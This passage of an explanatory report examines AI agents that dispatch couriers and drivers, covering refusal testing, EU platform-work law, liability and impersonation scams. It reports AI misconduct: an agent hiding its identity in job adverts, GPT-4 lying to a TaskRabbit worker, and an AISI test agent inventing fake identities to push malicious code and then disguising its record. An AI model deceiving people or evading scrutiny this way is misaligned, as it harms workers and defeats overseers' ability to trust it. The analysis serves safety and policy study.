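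Concealment could matter most for people who are used to obeying, because they would be the most likely to lose their caution if an agent hid its identity. In an exploratory analysis of the first experiment, those who said they usually followed their bosses without objecting showed a larger difference in how they responded to the human and the AI.

Agents may withhold their identity without being told to, as Luna did in its job advertisements. A company can prevent this with separate software that adds a notice to every message and a spoken introduction to every call. Disclosure would probably change little for an agent inside the dispatch system, because couriers already know that software chooses their offers, and the offer screen isn't presented as a message from a person.

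### When one refusal is not enough

A courier who refuses a job avoids its risks, but the job may still go ahead. If the job is dangerous, software that automatically looks for another courier passes the danger to whoever accepts it.

Let a be the chance that any one person accepts a harmful job, and let n be the number of people who receive the offer. If they decide independently, the chance that somebody accepts is

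1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

In Rank and Jacobson's study, 2 of 18 nurses were ready to give the overdose. If couriers accepted a harmful job at that rate, at least one would accept 45% of the time when it was offered to 5 of them, and 91% of the time when it was offered to 20. These percentages assume that couriers decide independently, but real couriers don't, because a burning building would put off nearly all of them. When the harm is harder to see, a large workforce makes it likely that somebody will accept.

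The person who finally accepts may also be the one least able to refuse safely. After 19 refusals, the job is likely to reach someone who is new, tired or short of money. An agent that raises its offer after each refusal will reach that person sooner.

Companies can fix much of this by recording why a courier declined. If the app had an "unsafe" button that stopped the job until staff had reviewed it, one alert courier could protect the other 19. Some couriers would use the button to get rid of badly paid jobs, so staff would have to handle false reports. Even with the button, no one would connect the landlord's three errands without comparing jobs for the same building or sender.

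### Testing refusal

Asking couriers what they would do is a poor test. Hofling's team also described the telephone call to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 said they would not give the drug. They were different people from those who received the call, and most were students, so the size of the gap between prediction and behavior is uncertain. In a 2025 study that Simply Psychology cites, 414 adults expected to be less obedient than other people in a famous experiment on electric shocks. Telling half of them how many of the original participants had obeyed did not significantly change their predictions for themselves.

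With the company's consent, an assessor should instead arrange a few orders that are visibly wrong but harmless. For example, the app could send couriers to collect a parcel from behind a fence marked "Danger", where a member of the test team waits to stop them. The assessor would count how many couriers refuse and how many report the problem, and time how long each one takes to reach a person who can cancel the order. Some of Hofling's nurses were distressed, so the test team should explain the exercise immediately afterwards and pay every courier in full.

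The records made after workers refuse a job matter as much as the refusals. The assessor should use them to check whether the app offered the same job to somebody else and whether those who declined received fewer or worse offers over the following week.

For an agent with open channels, the assessor should also pose as a worker and object to a job. The agent might cancel the job, pass the objection to a human, offer more money or try to persuade the worker that nothing is wrong. The assessor should then ask the agent whether it is a person.

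## Checking who answers in law

A company is legally responsible for what its dispatch software does, and critics of the comparison count this as another difference from an AI agent. Legal action usually comes after the other safeguards have failed, although the prospect of a fine or lawsuit can also make a company more careful beforehand.

Suppose a dispatch system sends a courier into a flooded underpass and she breaks her leg. The law can identify who is responsible for the order, make them compensate her, and deter them from sending another courier the same way. It may do one of these without the others. A court can hold the company responsible even if it has no money to pay her, and a regulator can fine the company enough to alarm its directors without any of the money going to her.

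### The Platform Work Directive

The most detailed rules for corporate dispatch are in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive. It applies to companies that organise paid work in the EU through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. It also covers systems that only support a human decision, so a company can't escape the rules by having an employee approve the software's recommendations.

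| Article | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| 9, transparency | Tell workers which decisions the systems make or support, the main factors they use and how much each factor counts |
| 10, human oversight | Evaluate the systems' effect on workers at least every two years, employ trained people with authority to override them, and leave any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account to a human |
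| 11, human review | Explain decisions, provide a contact person, answer requests for review in writing within two weeks, and correct or compensate for decisions that infringed a worker's rights |
| 12, safety | Assess the risks of the systems and avoid using them in ways that endanger workers or put undue pressure on them |
| 23, dismissal | Dismiss nobody for using these rights, and give written reasons to a worker who suspects that this happened |

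Article 10's ban on firing by algorithm does not cover ordinary orders. Software could still send the courier to the underpass without anyone's approval. If she refused to go and the company wanted to close her account, a person would have to make that decision.

Most of the rules on transparency, oversight and review also protect self-employed couriers, but Article 12 protects only workers with an employment relationship. A self-employed courier could therefore demand an explanation of the order that injured her, but could not rely on the safety rule that the order broke. Article 5 reduces this problem by presuming that a worker is an employee if the facts show that the company directs and controls the work. The company then has to prove otherwise.

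Courts disagree about what counts as control. The July 2026 JURIST commentary *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* contrasts two rulings on Uber. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber drivers were "workers" entitled to the minimum wage, but in January 2026 an appeals court in Amsterdam reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers.

The directive also requires national law to make clear who has the employer's duties when a court finds that an employment relationship exists. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, including confidential evidence. This matters to the injured courier, who may have only a screenshot of the offer, while the company has the route, the weather warnings and the record of who changed the costs.

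These rules do not distinguish between a formula and a language model, so they would still apply if a company put an agent inside its dispatch system. Article 9 would probably be the hardest to follow. A company could disclose the six-minute penalty in the two-driver example in one line, but it would struggle to state how much weight an agent gives a dangerous road if that weight varies each time. The company must also inform workers before making changes that affect their working conditions. Replacing one language model with another, as happened at Andon Market, might be such a change even if the instructions stay the same.

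### The missed deadline

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which governments had to bring into force by 2 December 2026. On 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli's *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026) counted only Estonia, Italy and Slovakia as having done so. On 4 December, Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) named those three and Lithuania as the only countries to have met the deadline.

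The list of four comes from an observatory that follows digital platforms. According to Europinione, a European Commission spokesperson confirmed only that most countries had not yet notified the Commission of their national laws. The Brussels Times reported that the Commission urged governments on the day of the deadline to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", but the paper named no country that had done so. The count of four may also understate existing protection, since Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employee status.

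*Keine Verbesserung für Lieferfahrer* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that Germany's labour ministry said ministries were still discussing its bill to implement the directive. Until that bill becomes law, a courier in Germany generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. The Commission can take a late government to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for delay on a separate directive on whistle-blowers. Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting because they hope the EU will weaken the rules, as employers' groups have requested.

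The EU's AI Act adds further duties for some dispatch software, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes allocating tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits. This would probably cover an agent that gives the last trip of the night to couriers who almost never decline, because it selects people by their behaviour, but probably not software that considers only distance. Companies using high-risk systems would need human oversight and logs of the system's operation.

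### Uber's €825 million fine

Since 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has restricted decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone's life. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under this rule, the second-largest GDPR fine so far.

The case began in 2020, when a French human rights group complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French regulator CNIL. The case passed to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

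Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports the regulator's findings for 2018 to 2022. Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare. It also permanently closed the accounts of some drivers with low ratings. Uber denies ever automating permanent closures and says the temporary suspensions were usually brief. It is appealing the fine.

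The authority held Uber responsible for the decisions, and for failing to tell drivers that software had made them, without having to decide which engineer was to blame. Identifying who was responsible worked about as well as anyone could expect, because every blocked driver knew which company ran the app.

Drivers receive none of the €825 million fine. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them. A driver who lost an account in 2018 may have waited eight years just for a regulator to find that Uber had broken the law.

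The effect on Uber's behaviour is harder to judge. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) puts the fine at 1.85% of the company's 2025 turnover and calls it "financially absorbable". Uber considers the fine disproportionate, partly because it had closed only 126 accounts in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The company says it ended the practices years ago. If so, the 2026 fine can't have caused the change, though fear of a penalty may have contributed to it. Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that three earlier Dutch fines against Uber also remain unresolved.

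Much of the appeal may depend on what counts as human review. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's dismissal of drivers for alleged fraud and found that the human involvement had been little more than symbolic. In a parallel case, it ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain automated decisions that affected drivers' pay. A lower court later ordered Uber to pay €584,000 because the company had still not given two drivers enough information.

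Real review could help workers considerably. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Companies later cleared nearly half of those workers. If the answers are accurate, about 15% of respondents had lost access to work over something they had not done.

### Companies that carried on

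Spain is a better test of deterrence because it changed its rules while several companies were competing for the same couriers. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that food couriers for the delivery company Glovo were employees, and in 2021 parliament wrote that status into law.

EUobserver's *EU gig-workers still exploited, despite landmark laws* reports that Just Eat responded by hiring couriers directly and signing an agreement with unions, while Uber Eats hired them through subcontractors. Glovo, the largest of the three, kept using self-employed couriers until 2025, according to Fernando García, a courier and activist. Spanish authorities are now seeking about €450 million from Glovo in fines and unpaid contributions. Its parent company, Delivery Hero, says Glovo has always followed Spanish rules.

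In Italy, the data protection authority fined Glovo's local arm, Foodinho, €2.6 million in 2021 and €5 million in 2024. The second investigation began after a courier died in a road accident in Florence and the company's system automatically sent him a message closing his account. In 2026 a Milan court put the Italian arms of Glovo and Deliveroo under judicial supervision over labour exploitation. That case concerned different conduct, so it doesn't show that Foodinho ignored the earlier fines.

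A simple calculation shows why a large fine can fail to change a company's behaviour. If G is what the company gains from breaking a rule, p is the chance of a penalty and F is its size, then breaking the rule still pays when

G > p × F

Suppose a delivery company saves €2 million a year by not checking routes for floods, and faces a 5% chance of a €20 million fine. The expected fine is €1 million, so a company that considers only money will skip the checks. If better records raise the chance of a penalty to 15%, the expected fine becomes €3 million and the checks are cheaper. Delay weakens the deterrent, because directors may give little weight to a fine that arrives after they have left.

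The formula also holds only if the company can pay. A startup with €500,000 can't lose more than that, so a 15% chance of a €20 million fine is an expected loss of only €75,000. This would matter if small firms began to run agents that can hire hundreds of people. Uber's wealth makes it a better target for a lawsuit than most companies that might deploy an agent. An injured courier may get more from compulsory insurance than from a higher maximum fine.

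### Why nobody can sue the agent

An AI agent has no legal personality, so it can't own property, owe a debt or appear in court as a defendant. If a court ordered an agent to pay the injured courier, the only money to collect would be what the company had put on the agent's card. If the company switched the agent off, it could start an identical copy the next morning.

Courts look for the person or company that used the software. When an agent in a company's dispatch system offers a courier $7.50 for a delivery, the company is making the offer, and it owes her the money if she accepts and does the job.

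In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small case about an airline chatbot that had wrongly told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

California has since written a similar principle into law. AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If a company's agent sent a courier into the underpass, the company could not escape liability by arguing that the agent had chosen the route.

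AB 316 leaves other defences in place, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The company could still argue that the underpass had flooded a minute earlier and that nobody could have known. The law doesn't give the courier a new right to compensation, so she would still need a legal ground for her claim, such as negligence, and evidence to support it.

If the agent's software was defective, she may be able to sue its developer as well as the delivery company under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It lets people injured by a defective product claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless.

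The courier would still have to prove the defect, her injury and the connection between them, although a court can presume some of this when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A harmful order is not always evidence of a defect. If managers had told the agent to ignore flood warnings, the software might have worked as intended. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as the pay a courier loses when an agent wrongly suspends her account.

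### Harm that nobody intended

On RentAHuman, the website where agents can post tasks in free text, even the other party's identity is less certain. JURIST's commentator, an Iranian lawyer who signed up to see how the site worked, notes that it describes agents as hiring and managing people. That wording does not settle who owes the worker money. It could be the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account or the site itself.

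He also says the site's terms might disclaim responsibility for what agents post. Such a clause might limit what workers who accepted the terms could claim from the site. It would not normally bind someone who never signed up, such as the elderly tenant whose heaters a hired worker took away.

The commentator's most worrying example resembles the landlord's errands. Someone who wants to learn a person's daily routine has an agent pay different workers to note when that person leaves a building, photograph an address and record which car is outside a house at night. The commentator doubts that a victim or prosecutor could easily hold anyone responsible.

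In that example, though, a human wanted the information and gave the instruction. If that person intended to stalk somebody, prosecutors could charge them without a new theory of AI responsibility, but would have to find them. RentAHuman pays workers through ordinary cards and bank transfers, which should leave records that the police can request and use to trace the person, unless they used a stolen card or a false identity.

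Criminal law is harder to apply when the person who gave the instruction meant no harm. Suppose a property manager asks an agent to find out whether a flat is occupied, and the agent has the tenant followed for a week. Crimes such as stalking generally require intent, knowledge or recklessness. The manager may have had none of these, and the agent can't be guilty of anything, even though the tenant has suffered the harm that stalking laws exist to prevent.

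The tenant might have a better chance in a civil court, because negligence doesn't require the manager to have foreseen the exact plan. Anyone who lets an agent pay strangers to investigate a home can foresee that it might invade somebody's privacy, even if, as the commentator argues, an agent can produce an unlawful instruction that its user could not have predicted. This is a good reason to think that existing law covers many cases that seem new.

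A gap in liability remains when the company took reasonable care. An employer must usually pay for harm that an employee negligently causes at work, even if it supervised the employee properly. That rule applies only if the employee broke a legal duty, but an agent has no legal duties to break. A court could extend the rule to agents or decide that the company's own duty covers every tool it uses. Until courts settle the point, a careful company whose agent behaves unpredictably may have a defence that it would not have if a human dispatcher had given the same order.

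Existing law therefore looks adequate when a solvent company deploys an agent and could have prevented the harm with reasonable care. It looks much weaker when the company was careful, has no money or can't be found. New rules on AI liability would help when the company was careful, and compulsory insurance would help when it can't pay, but neither would do much when nobody can identify the operator.

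### Deterrence works on people

A fine can change a company's behaviour because directors don't want to lose money, their jobs or their reputations. Individuals can also face legal penalties. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) notes that wrongly treating employees as self-employed can lead to criminal sanctions in some countries.

An AI agent has no salary or liberty to lose. A company can tell it to obey the law, and the agent may cite a possible fine when it explains a decision, but the threat of a fine influences the agent only because somebody included the law in its instructions or training. Even then, the agent may forget the rule or give it too little weight.

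Luna reportedly breached Californian labour law when an employee worked every day in May. If a regulator acted, Andon Labs would have to answer as the legal employer, and Luna would lose nothing. Deterrence would therefore have to work through the people at the lab, who might add software that rejects any rota without a rest day. That software would prevent another breach even if Luna forgot the rule again.

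The law can therefore make an agent safer by giving people a reason to build the other safeguards, such as limits on orders and alarms for harm to workers. This takes time, and the agent continues to send orders while somebody discovers the harm, traces it to the company and persuades the people in charge that it could cost them more than the fix.

### The same injury in three arrangements

When an agent inside the dispatch system sends the courier into the underpass, she knows whose app she was using, and the company has the order in its log. She can claim compensation from that company, as she could with the old software. The delivery company and the model's developer may blame each other, but their contract can settle how they share the cost. Deterrence also works much as it did before, provided the company's staff can change or remove the agent.

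An agent with open channels could leave a worker with much less evidence. If it phoned her, offered €20 and gave no company name, she might not know whom to sue unless the payment or phone number could be traced to the company. Even if she can identify the company, the Platform Work Directive may not apply, because it covers only businesses that organise people's work as an essential part of their service. A shop whose agent occasionally pays somebody for an errand would probably not be covered. She could still rely on ordinary negligence law, and on the GDPR if the company had processed her data unlawfully.

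The company may also not learn of the order until her lawyer writes. The threat of a lawsuit does little to prevent another such phone call unless managers record what the agent does outside the dispatch system, because they can't guard against calls they don't know about.

The law may fail to identify an impersonator, as it has with the scammers behind the Ohio pickup. The courier could still seek compensation from the delivery company if its poor security let the impersonator use an employee's login, or if it had ignored earlier reports of the same trick. That possibility gives the company a reason to protect its logins but does not deter the impersonator. If the impersonator is an AI agent, the threat of punishment can deter only whoever runs it, who may be in another country or unaware of what it is doing.

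### Tracing an order to a person

An assessor can test accountability before anyone is hurt. The assessor should pick 20 orders from the past month and ask for the legal entity behind each one, the manager responsible for the system that sent it, and the insurance policy that would cover an injury. The sample should include phone calls and direct messages if the agent can make or send them. The assessor should also ask a few of the workers which company they thought had hired them. If their answers differ from the company's, an injured worker might first sue the wrong firm.

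The assessor should read the insurance policy carefully, since it may cover accidents during deliveries but exclude jobs that an agent arranges by phone. The assessor should also check how much the model's developer has agreed to pay if its software causes harm. A cap equal to the monthly subscription fee would cover little of a claim against the delivery company for a broken leg.

Suspensions need a separate check because Article 10 requires a human to decide on them. The assessor could take the last 50 accounts that the company closed and find out who made each decision, how long they had the file open and how often they disagreed with the software. If one employee approved all 50 in ten minutes, an average of 12 seconds each, a court might well conclude that the software had made the decisions, even though the company could name a human for each one.

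## Testing an impersonated dispatcher

A company can test its own AI agent, limit its tools and switch it off, but it can't do any of this to an impersonator. The company can only check orders for signs that they are fake, or have its workers check them. How well these checks work depends on how the order reaches the worker.

### Three routes to a worker

Someone posing as a customer can place an order in the real app. Someone with access to a real dispatcher's account can create or change orders in the company's system. An impersonator can also phone or message a worker directly, claiming to be the dispatcher, a customer or the support desk.

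| Safeguard | False customer in the app | Real dispatcher's account | Direct call or message |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's objective | Still decides who gets the job | No effect if the account can assign jobs by hand | No effect |
| Order vocabulary | Applies | Applies, but staff usually have more options than customers | No effect |
| Operations team | Can see the order | Can see the order, apparently from a colleague | May see only a worker going the wrong way |
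| Worker's refusal | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Legal responsibility | Points to the account holder, perhaps under a false name | Points first to the owner of the login | Points to a phone number or email address |

The worker can refuse on every route, but often knows less than anybody else about where the order came from.

### False customers in Moscow and Ohio

On 1 September 2022, drivers for Yandex Taxi, Russia's largest ride-hailing service, received dozens of fake orders for one location in western Moscow. Holroyd reports in *Gridlock as hackers order hundreds of taxis to same place in Moscow* that the arriving cars jammed the surrounding roads. Forbes reported that the jam lasted more than two hours. Yandex blamed attackers who wanted to disrupt the service, and said it would arrange compensation for drivers stuck for at least 40 minutes.

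In this real case, the harm came from the combination of orders, and only Yandex could have noticed it before the cars arrived, by counting the orders. The company later said it had improved its algorithm for detecting such attacks but gave no evidence of how well the new version works.

Counting would not have helped in Ohio, where a single order led to a death. On 25 March 2024, scammers phoned William Brock, an 81-year-old in South Charleston. They told him that his grandson had been in a crash and needed bail money, and demanded that he give $12,000 to a driver who was on the way (Karimi, *The last time she spoke to her son*). Police believe that the caller or an accomplice then used Uber to request a package pickup from Brock's house (Scolforo, 2024, *Uber and authorities are probing hoax calls*).

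The driver who accepted was Lo-Letha Toland-Hall, who was 61 and had driven for Uber for about ten years. She knew nothing about the calls. Brock thought she had come to rob him, held her at gunpoint and shot her six times.

A jury convicted Brock of murder in January 2026. WCPO's *83-year-old man convicted of killing Uber driver* reports that the county prosecutor said after the verdict that nobody had yet brought the scammers to justice. Brock received 21 years to life, according to Court TV's *Man sentenced for killing Uber driver sent to his home by scammers* (2026). By then the FBI had led the scam investigation for almost two years, according to WHIO-TV.

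Uber didn't ban the account that ordered the trip until after the shooting. The order was for a common type of job at a real address, so it would have passed a check of the order form. Toland-Hall's experience didn't protect her either, since nothing in an ordinary pickup request would have warned her.

Brock had caught the scammers lying. He testified that one of the callers sounded like his grandson, but when he asked what his grandson drove, they said a Ford pickup, and he knew it was a semitrailer. Asking about a private fact exposed the lie even though the voice had sounded right. But it left Toland-Hall in more danger, because Brock now assumed that whoever arrived was part of the plot. To protect the worker, the worker has to be warned as well as the intended victim.

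Karimi links the case to the growth of voice scams that use AI. The only sign of AI in Brock's account is the voice that resembled his grandson's, and a human caller could have sounded enough like the grandson to fool a frightened man. The case is therefore not good evidence of what AI can do, but it does show that a fraudster can use a dispatch app to send an unsuspecting person into danger.

Other scammers also send couriers to people's homes. Scolforo cites an FBI figure of more than $55 million lost in the last eight months of 2023 to scams in which criminals posed as officials and had couriers collect money, or had victims buy gold and other precious metals. Some of those couriers were presumably criminals themselves, so the figure doesn't show how often scammers deceive drivers.

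### An employee's login at DoorDash

A DoorDash employee's login can let someone choose the courier for an order, which the company's order form does not let a business do. Five people used insider access to take more than $2.5 million from DoorDash between November 2020 and February 2021, according to *Members Of Conspiracy To Steal More Than $2.5 Million From DoorDash Sentenced* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). All five pleaded guilty, and four received prison terms of 12 to 25 months.

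The group created fake customers and couriers. One member, a DoorDash courier named Sayee Chaitanya Reddy Devagiri, placed expensive orders as a customer, then used an employee's login to manually assign them to courier accounts the group controlled. Those accounts reported deliveries that never happened, and DoorDash paid for them. He then changed the orders from "delivered" back to "in process" and repeated the process. *Former Delivery Driver Pleads Guilty To Defrauding San Francisco Food Delivery Company* (2025), an earlier statement from the same office, adds that a cycle usually took less than five minutes and the group repeated it hundreds of times for many of the orders.

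The login belonged to one of the five, Tyler Thomas Bottenhorn, whom DoorDash had employed briefly in 2020, according to the office's *Four Defendants Charged With Multi-Million-Dollar Fraud Targeting San Francisco Delivery Company*.

A person with the right login could therefore overrule the dispatch software's choice of courier, and the system would treat the result as legitimate. No customer needs the same meal delivered 300 times, which would take 25 hours at five minutes a cycle. Separate software with a simple rule against paying twice for one order, whoever was logged in, might have prevented much of the loss.

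The fraud is weaker evidence about whether couriers would obey, because the group sent its orders to its own accounts and nobody had to travel. But it does suggest that the same login could have sent real couriers to real addresses.

An AI dispatcher gives outsiders another way to send a false order. An outsider may not need the agent's password if a message can persuade the agent to issue the order. Anthropic found that the shopkeeping agent in Project Vend was naive about impostors, and an agent with open channels gets messages from strangers all day. If it accepts a stranger's claim to be the regional manager, the courier receives the false order from a genuine account.

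### False dispatchers in freight

There is more evidence about direct deception in freight, where one stolen load can justify days of preparation. The FBI's *Cyber-Enabled Strategic Cargo Theft Surging* (April 2026) warned about criminals who break into the accounts of freight brokers and trucking companies and do business in their names. They accept real loads, hand them to other drivers with altered paperwork, and change the destination. The FBI calls these drivers "partially unwitting". The impersonated trucking company may not find out until a broker asks it about a missing load.

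Other thieves deceive the driver who already has the load. *Organized crime drives surge in high-value cargo theft* reports that some groups learn which company is carrying a shipment, pose as its representatives and misdirect the driver. Correct names and shipment details make the impostors believable. This is the closest documented equivalent to a false dispatcher phoning a courier, and it suggests that workers will follow such orders when the details are right.

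The best-known figures come from CargoNet, which records cargo theft in the United States and Canada and belongs to the insurance-data company Verisk. Verisk CargoNet (2026) estimated losses of nearly $725 million for 2025, up 60% from 2024. CargoNet has since published figures for three quarters of 2026.

| Period | Events | Estimated losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3,594 | nearly $725 million |
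| First quarter of 2026 | 767 | $131.6 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 677 | $304.6 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 547 | $230.1 million |

The first-quarter figures come from Verisk CargoNet's *Incident Volume Falls as Organized Crime Reshapes Cargo Theft Landscape* (2026), and the second-quarter figures from its *Cargo theft losses more than double to $304 million in Q2* (2026). The third-quarter count, a third lower than a year earlier, is also from Verisk CargoNet, and the loss for that quarter is from Land Line's *Don’t be a turkey*. Losses rose in the second quarter even though the number of events fell, because a few thefts of metals and computer equipment were worth millions of dollars each.

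These totals cover all cargo theft, including trailers that thieves drove away. The FBI repeats the $725 million in its notice about impersonation, so a reader could mistakenly attribute the whole sum to impostors. CargoNet's category of "fictitious pickups" is more relevant and accounted for 158 of the 677 events (23%) in the second quarter of 2026. That was only 4% fewer than a year earlier, while events classed as theft fell by 23%. Neither category shows how many drivers followed a false instruction.

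### How much AI would change

The DoorDash fraud and the Moscow traffic jam both happened before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the FBI's notice describes the freight schemes without mentioning AI. People who want to misdirect drivers have to spend time researching shipments and holding convincing conversations, but an AI agent might do this for hundreds of drivers at once.

Working hours may limit that growth. Across five years of Labor Day holidays, Verisk CargoNet (2026) counted 24 to 28 incidents on each day of the three-day weekend and 44 to 55 on each of the four working days around it. It notes that deceptive schemes depend on staff being at work and answering phones. An AI agent could make calls all weekend, but most of the people it needed to deceive would be at home. If the company's own dispatcher were also an AI agent, someone could try to deceive it at any hour.

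### Cloned voices

A driver may trust a phone call because the voice is familiar. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested how well cloned voices fool listeners. They used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people, and 604 listeners took part in one of two experiments.

In the first experiment, listeners heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without knowing that some of the voices were artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same voice, they judged the speaker to be the same about 80% of the time. The typical listener made that judgement for only 11% of pairs in which two different people with similar voices spoke, so listeners weren't just saying yes to everything.

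In the second experiment, listeners had to say whether a voice was real. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices. Earlier studies found accuracy of 70% to 80%, but with older cloning methods.

Suppose one in every 1,000 calls to drivers uses a cloned voice, and drivers hang up whenever a voice seems artificial. At the rates Barrington and colleagues found, drivers would catch the false call 61% of the time, but they would also hang up on about 326 of the 999 genuine callers, so they would soon stop hanging up. Real drivers might do worse than the study's listeners, who had been told to listen for artificial voices and could concentrate on that task.

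In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, a smaller study, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 clips of scam scripts to 22 people, who correctly identified whether the voice was human or AI only 37.5% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The exact figure means little because there were so few listeners and only two human speakers, both reading scripts with the "ums" written in. The human readers may simply have sounded stilted, since most listeners labelled five of the eight human clips as AI. The voices were also generic, so the study doesn't show whether a driver would mistake a cloned voice for a particular dispatcher's.

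*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) concludes from recent studies that people cannot reliably identify these voices unaided.

Knowing the dispatcher's voice may give some protection. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* notes that its listeners did not know the people whose voices were cloned, and that a clone may be less convincing to people who know the speaker well. A truck driver who has talked to the same dispatcher every morning for six years might notice something wrong, but a food courier who has never spoken to anyone at the company has no familiar voice to compare with the clone.

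Using voice-recognition software instead of the driver's ear would not prove that the voice is the dispatcher's. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) argues that voices are not unique biometric imprints and notes that recent systems can imitate a speaker from a short recording.

Asking "Is this an AI?" also becomes less useful once a company has its own AI dispatcher. Genuine calls then have an artificial voice too, so the driver has to work out whose AI is calling.

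### False identities in a British test

An impersonator using a cloned voice also needs something persuasive to say. In a 2023 test before its release, GPT-4 told a worker on the errands site TaskRabbit that it was visually impaired, to get help with a puzzle designed to keep bots out. Bhatti and colleagues also cite controlled experiments in which ViKing, a system combining a language model, a synthetic voice and a telephone connection, obtained sensitive information from people at substantial rates.

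A more recent case involved a real person who had not agreed to take part. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was running a cybersecurity exercise. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, one agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

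The maintainer refused the code. The agent had been given a puzzle to solve, and it tried deceiving people as one method, though nobody had instructed it to.

AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. That rate is not an estimate of how often it would misbehave at work, because AISI had turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and given the agents open internet access. In some runs, a faulty instruction also made the puzzle seem impossible to solve within the rules. The runs were not independent either, since some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI also can't yet say how far the agent believed it was dealing with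 real people.

The refusal is encouraging, but a software maintainer is better placed to refuse than a courier. Maintainers expect code from strangers, can read it before accepting it, and can take a week to decide, whereas a courier gets a sealed bag and a deadline. AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

An agent that uses several identities is also a particular worry for dispatch, because it could undermine the check of asking colleagues. In the hospital studies, far fewer nurses prepared an overdose when they could consult colleagues, though other conditions had changed too. A courier who asks in a group chat whether an order is genuine might get three reassuring answers that all come from one agent.

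Nobody appears to have documented an AI agent posing as a dispatcher and sending a worker somewhere. There is separate evidence that people can't reliably tell some artificial voices from real ones, that an agent has invented identities without being told to, and that drivers have followed human impostors. An agent could plausibly use such a voice to impersonate a dispatcher, but how often this would succeed is unknown.

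### Which checks cover which arrangement

Companies can limit orders to the app, have workers call back on a known number, require a code at pickup, or check the identities of the people involved, but each of these measures has a gap in at least one of the three arrangements.

| Check | Agent inside the dispatch system | Agent with open channels | Impersonator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders valid only in the app | Fails, because the agent's bad orders are also in the app | Works if the agent can't change orders in the app | Stops calls and messages, but not false customers or stolen logins |
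| Call-back | Works if a person answers and can cancel the order | Fails if the agent answers | Fails if the impersonator controls the number |
| Pickup codes | Fails, because the agent's orders come with valid codes | Fails for jobs outside the app | Fails if the impersonator placed the order or controls the account |
| Identity checks | Fails, because the agent has permission to give orders | Fails for the same reason | Makes false accounts harder to get, but fails against stolen or purchased identities |

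All four check whether an order is authorised, so they do little about a harmful order from an authorised agent. The company's internal limits and alarms are meant to handle that case.

### Orders valid only in the app

This rule addresses false calls and messages. Customers and dispatchers may still phone a courier to explain where the door is, but a new address, price or item counts only when it appears in the app, so the courier doesn't have to judge anyone's voice or story.

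A written rule won't be enough. Nearly all the nurses in the original overdose study ignored a rule against telephone orders. Software can support the rule by blocking delivery confirmation and payment if the courier is far from the recorded address. By then the courier has already made the trip, so the app should also show a warning when a courier sets off in the wrong direction.

The main drawback is lost flexibility, because staff have to enter every change and couriers without a signal can't receive one. Emergencies need an exception, because a courier heading for a flooded road should obey a call to turn back even if nobody can verify it. A false order to stop usually only makes a meal late. In freight it can do more harm, since thieves also look for unattended loaded trailers.

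A company whose agent uses open channels may unintentionally weaken this defence. If the agent regularly phones couriers with new jobs, they learn that a phoned order can be genuine, which helps an impersonator. The company could let the agent talk to couriers freely but require every change to go through the app.

### Calling back

The FBI advises freight companies to verify shipment requests and pickups independently, using a second method, before they release a load. In practice, this often means hanging up and calling a number already on file, which stops an impostor who has done no more than use someone else's name.

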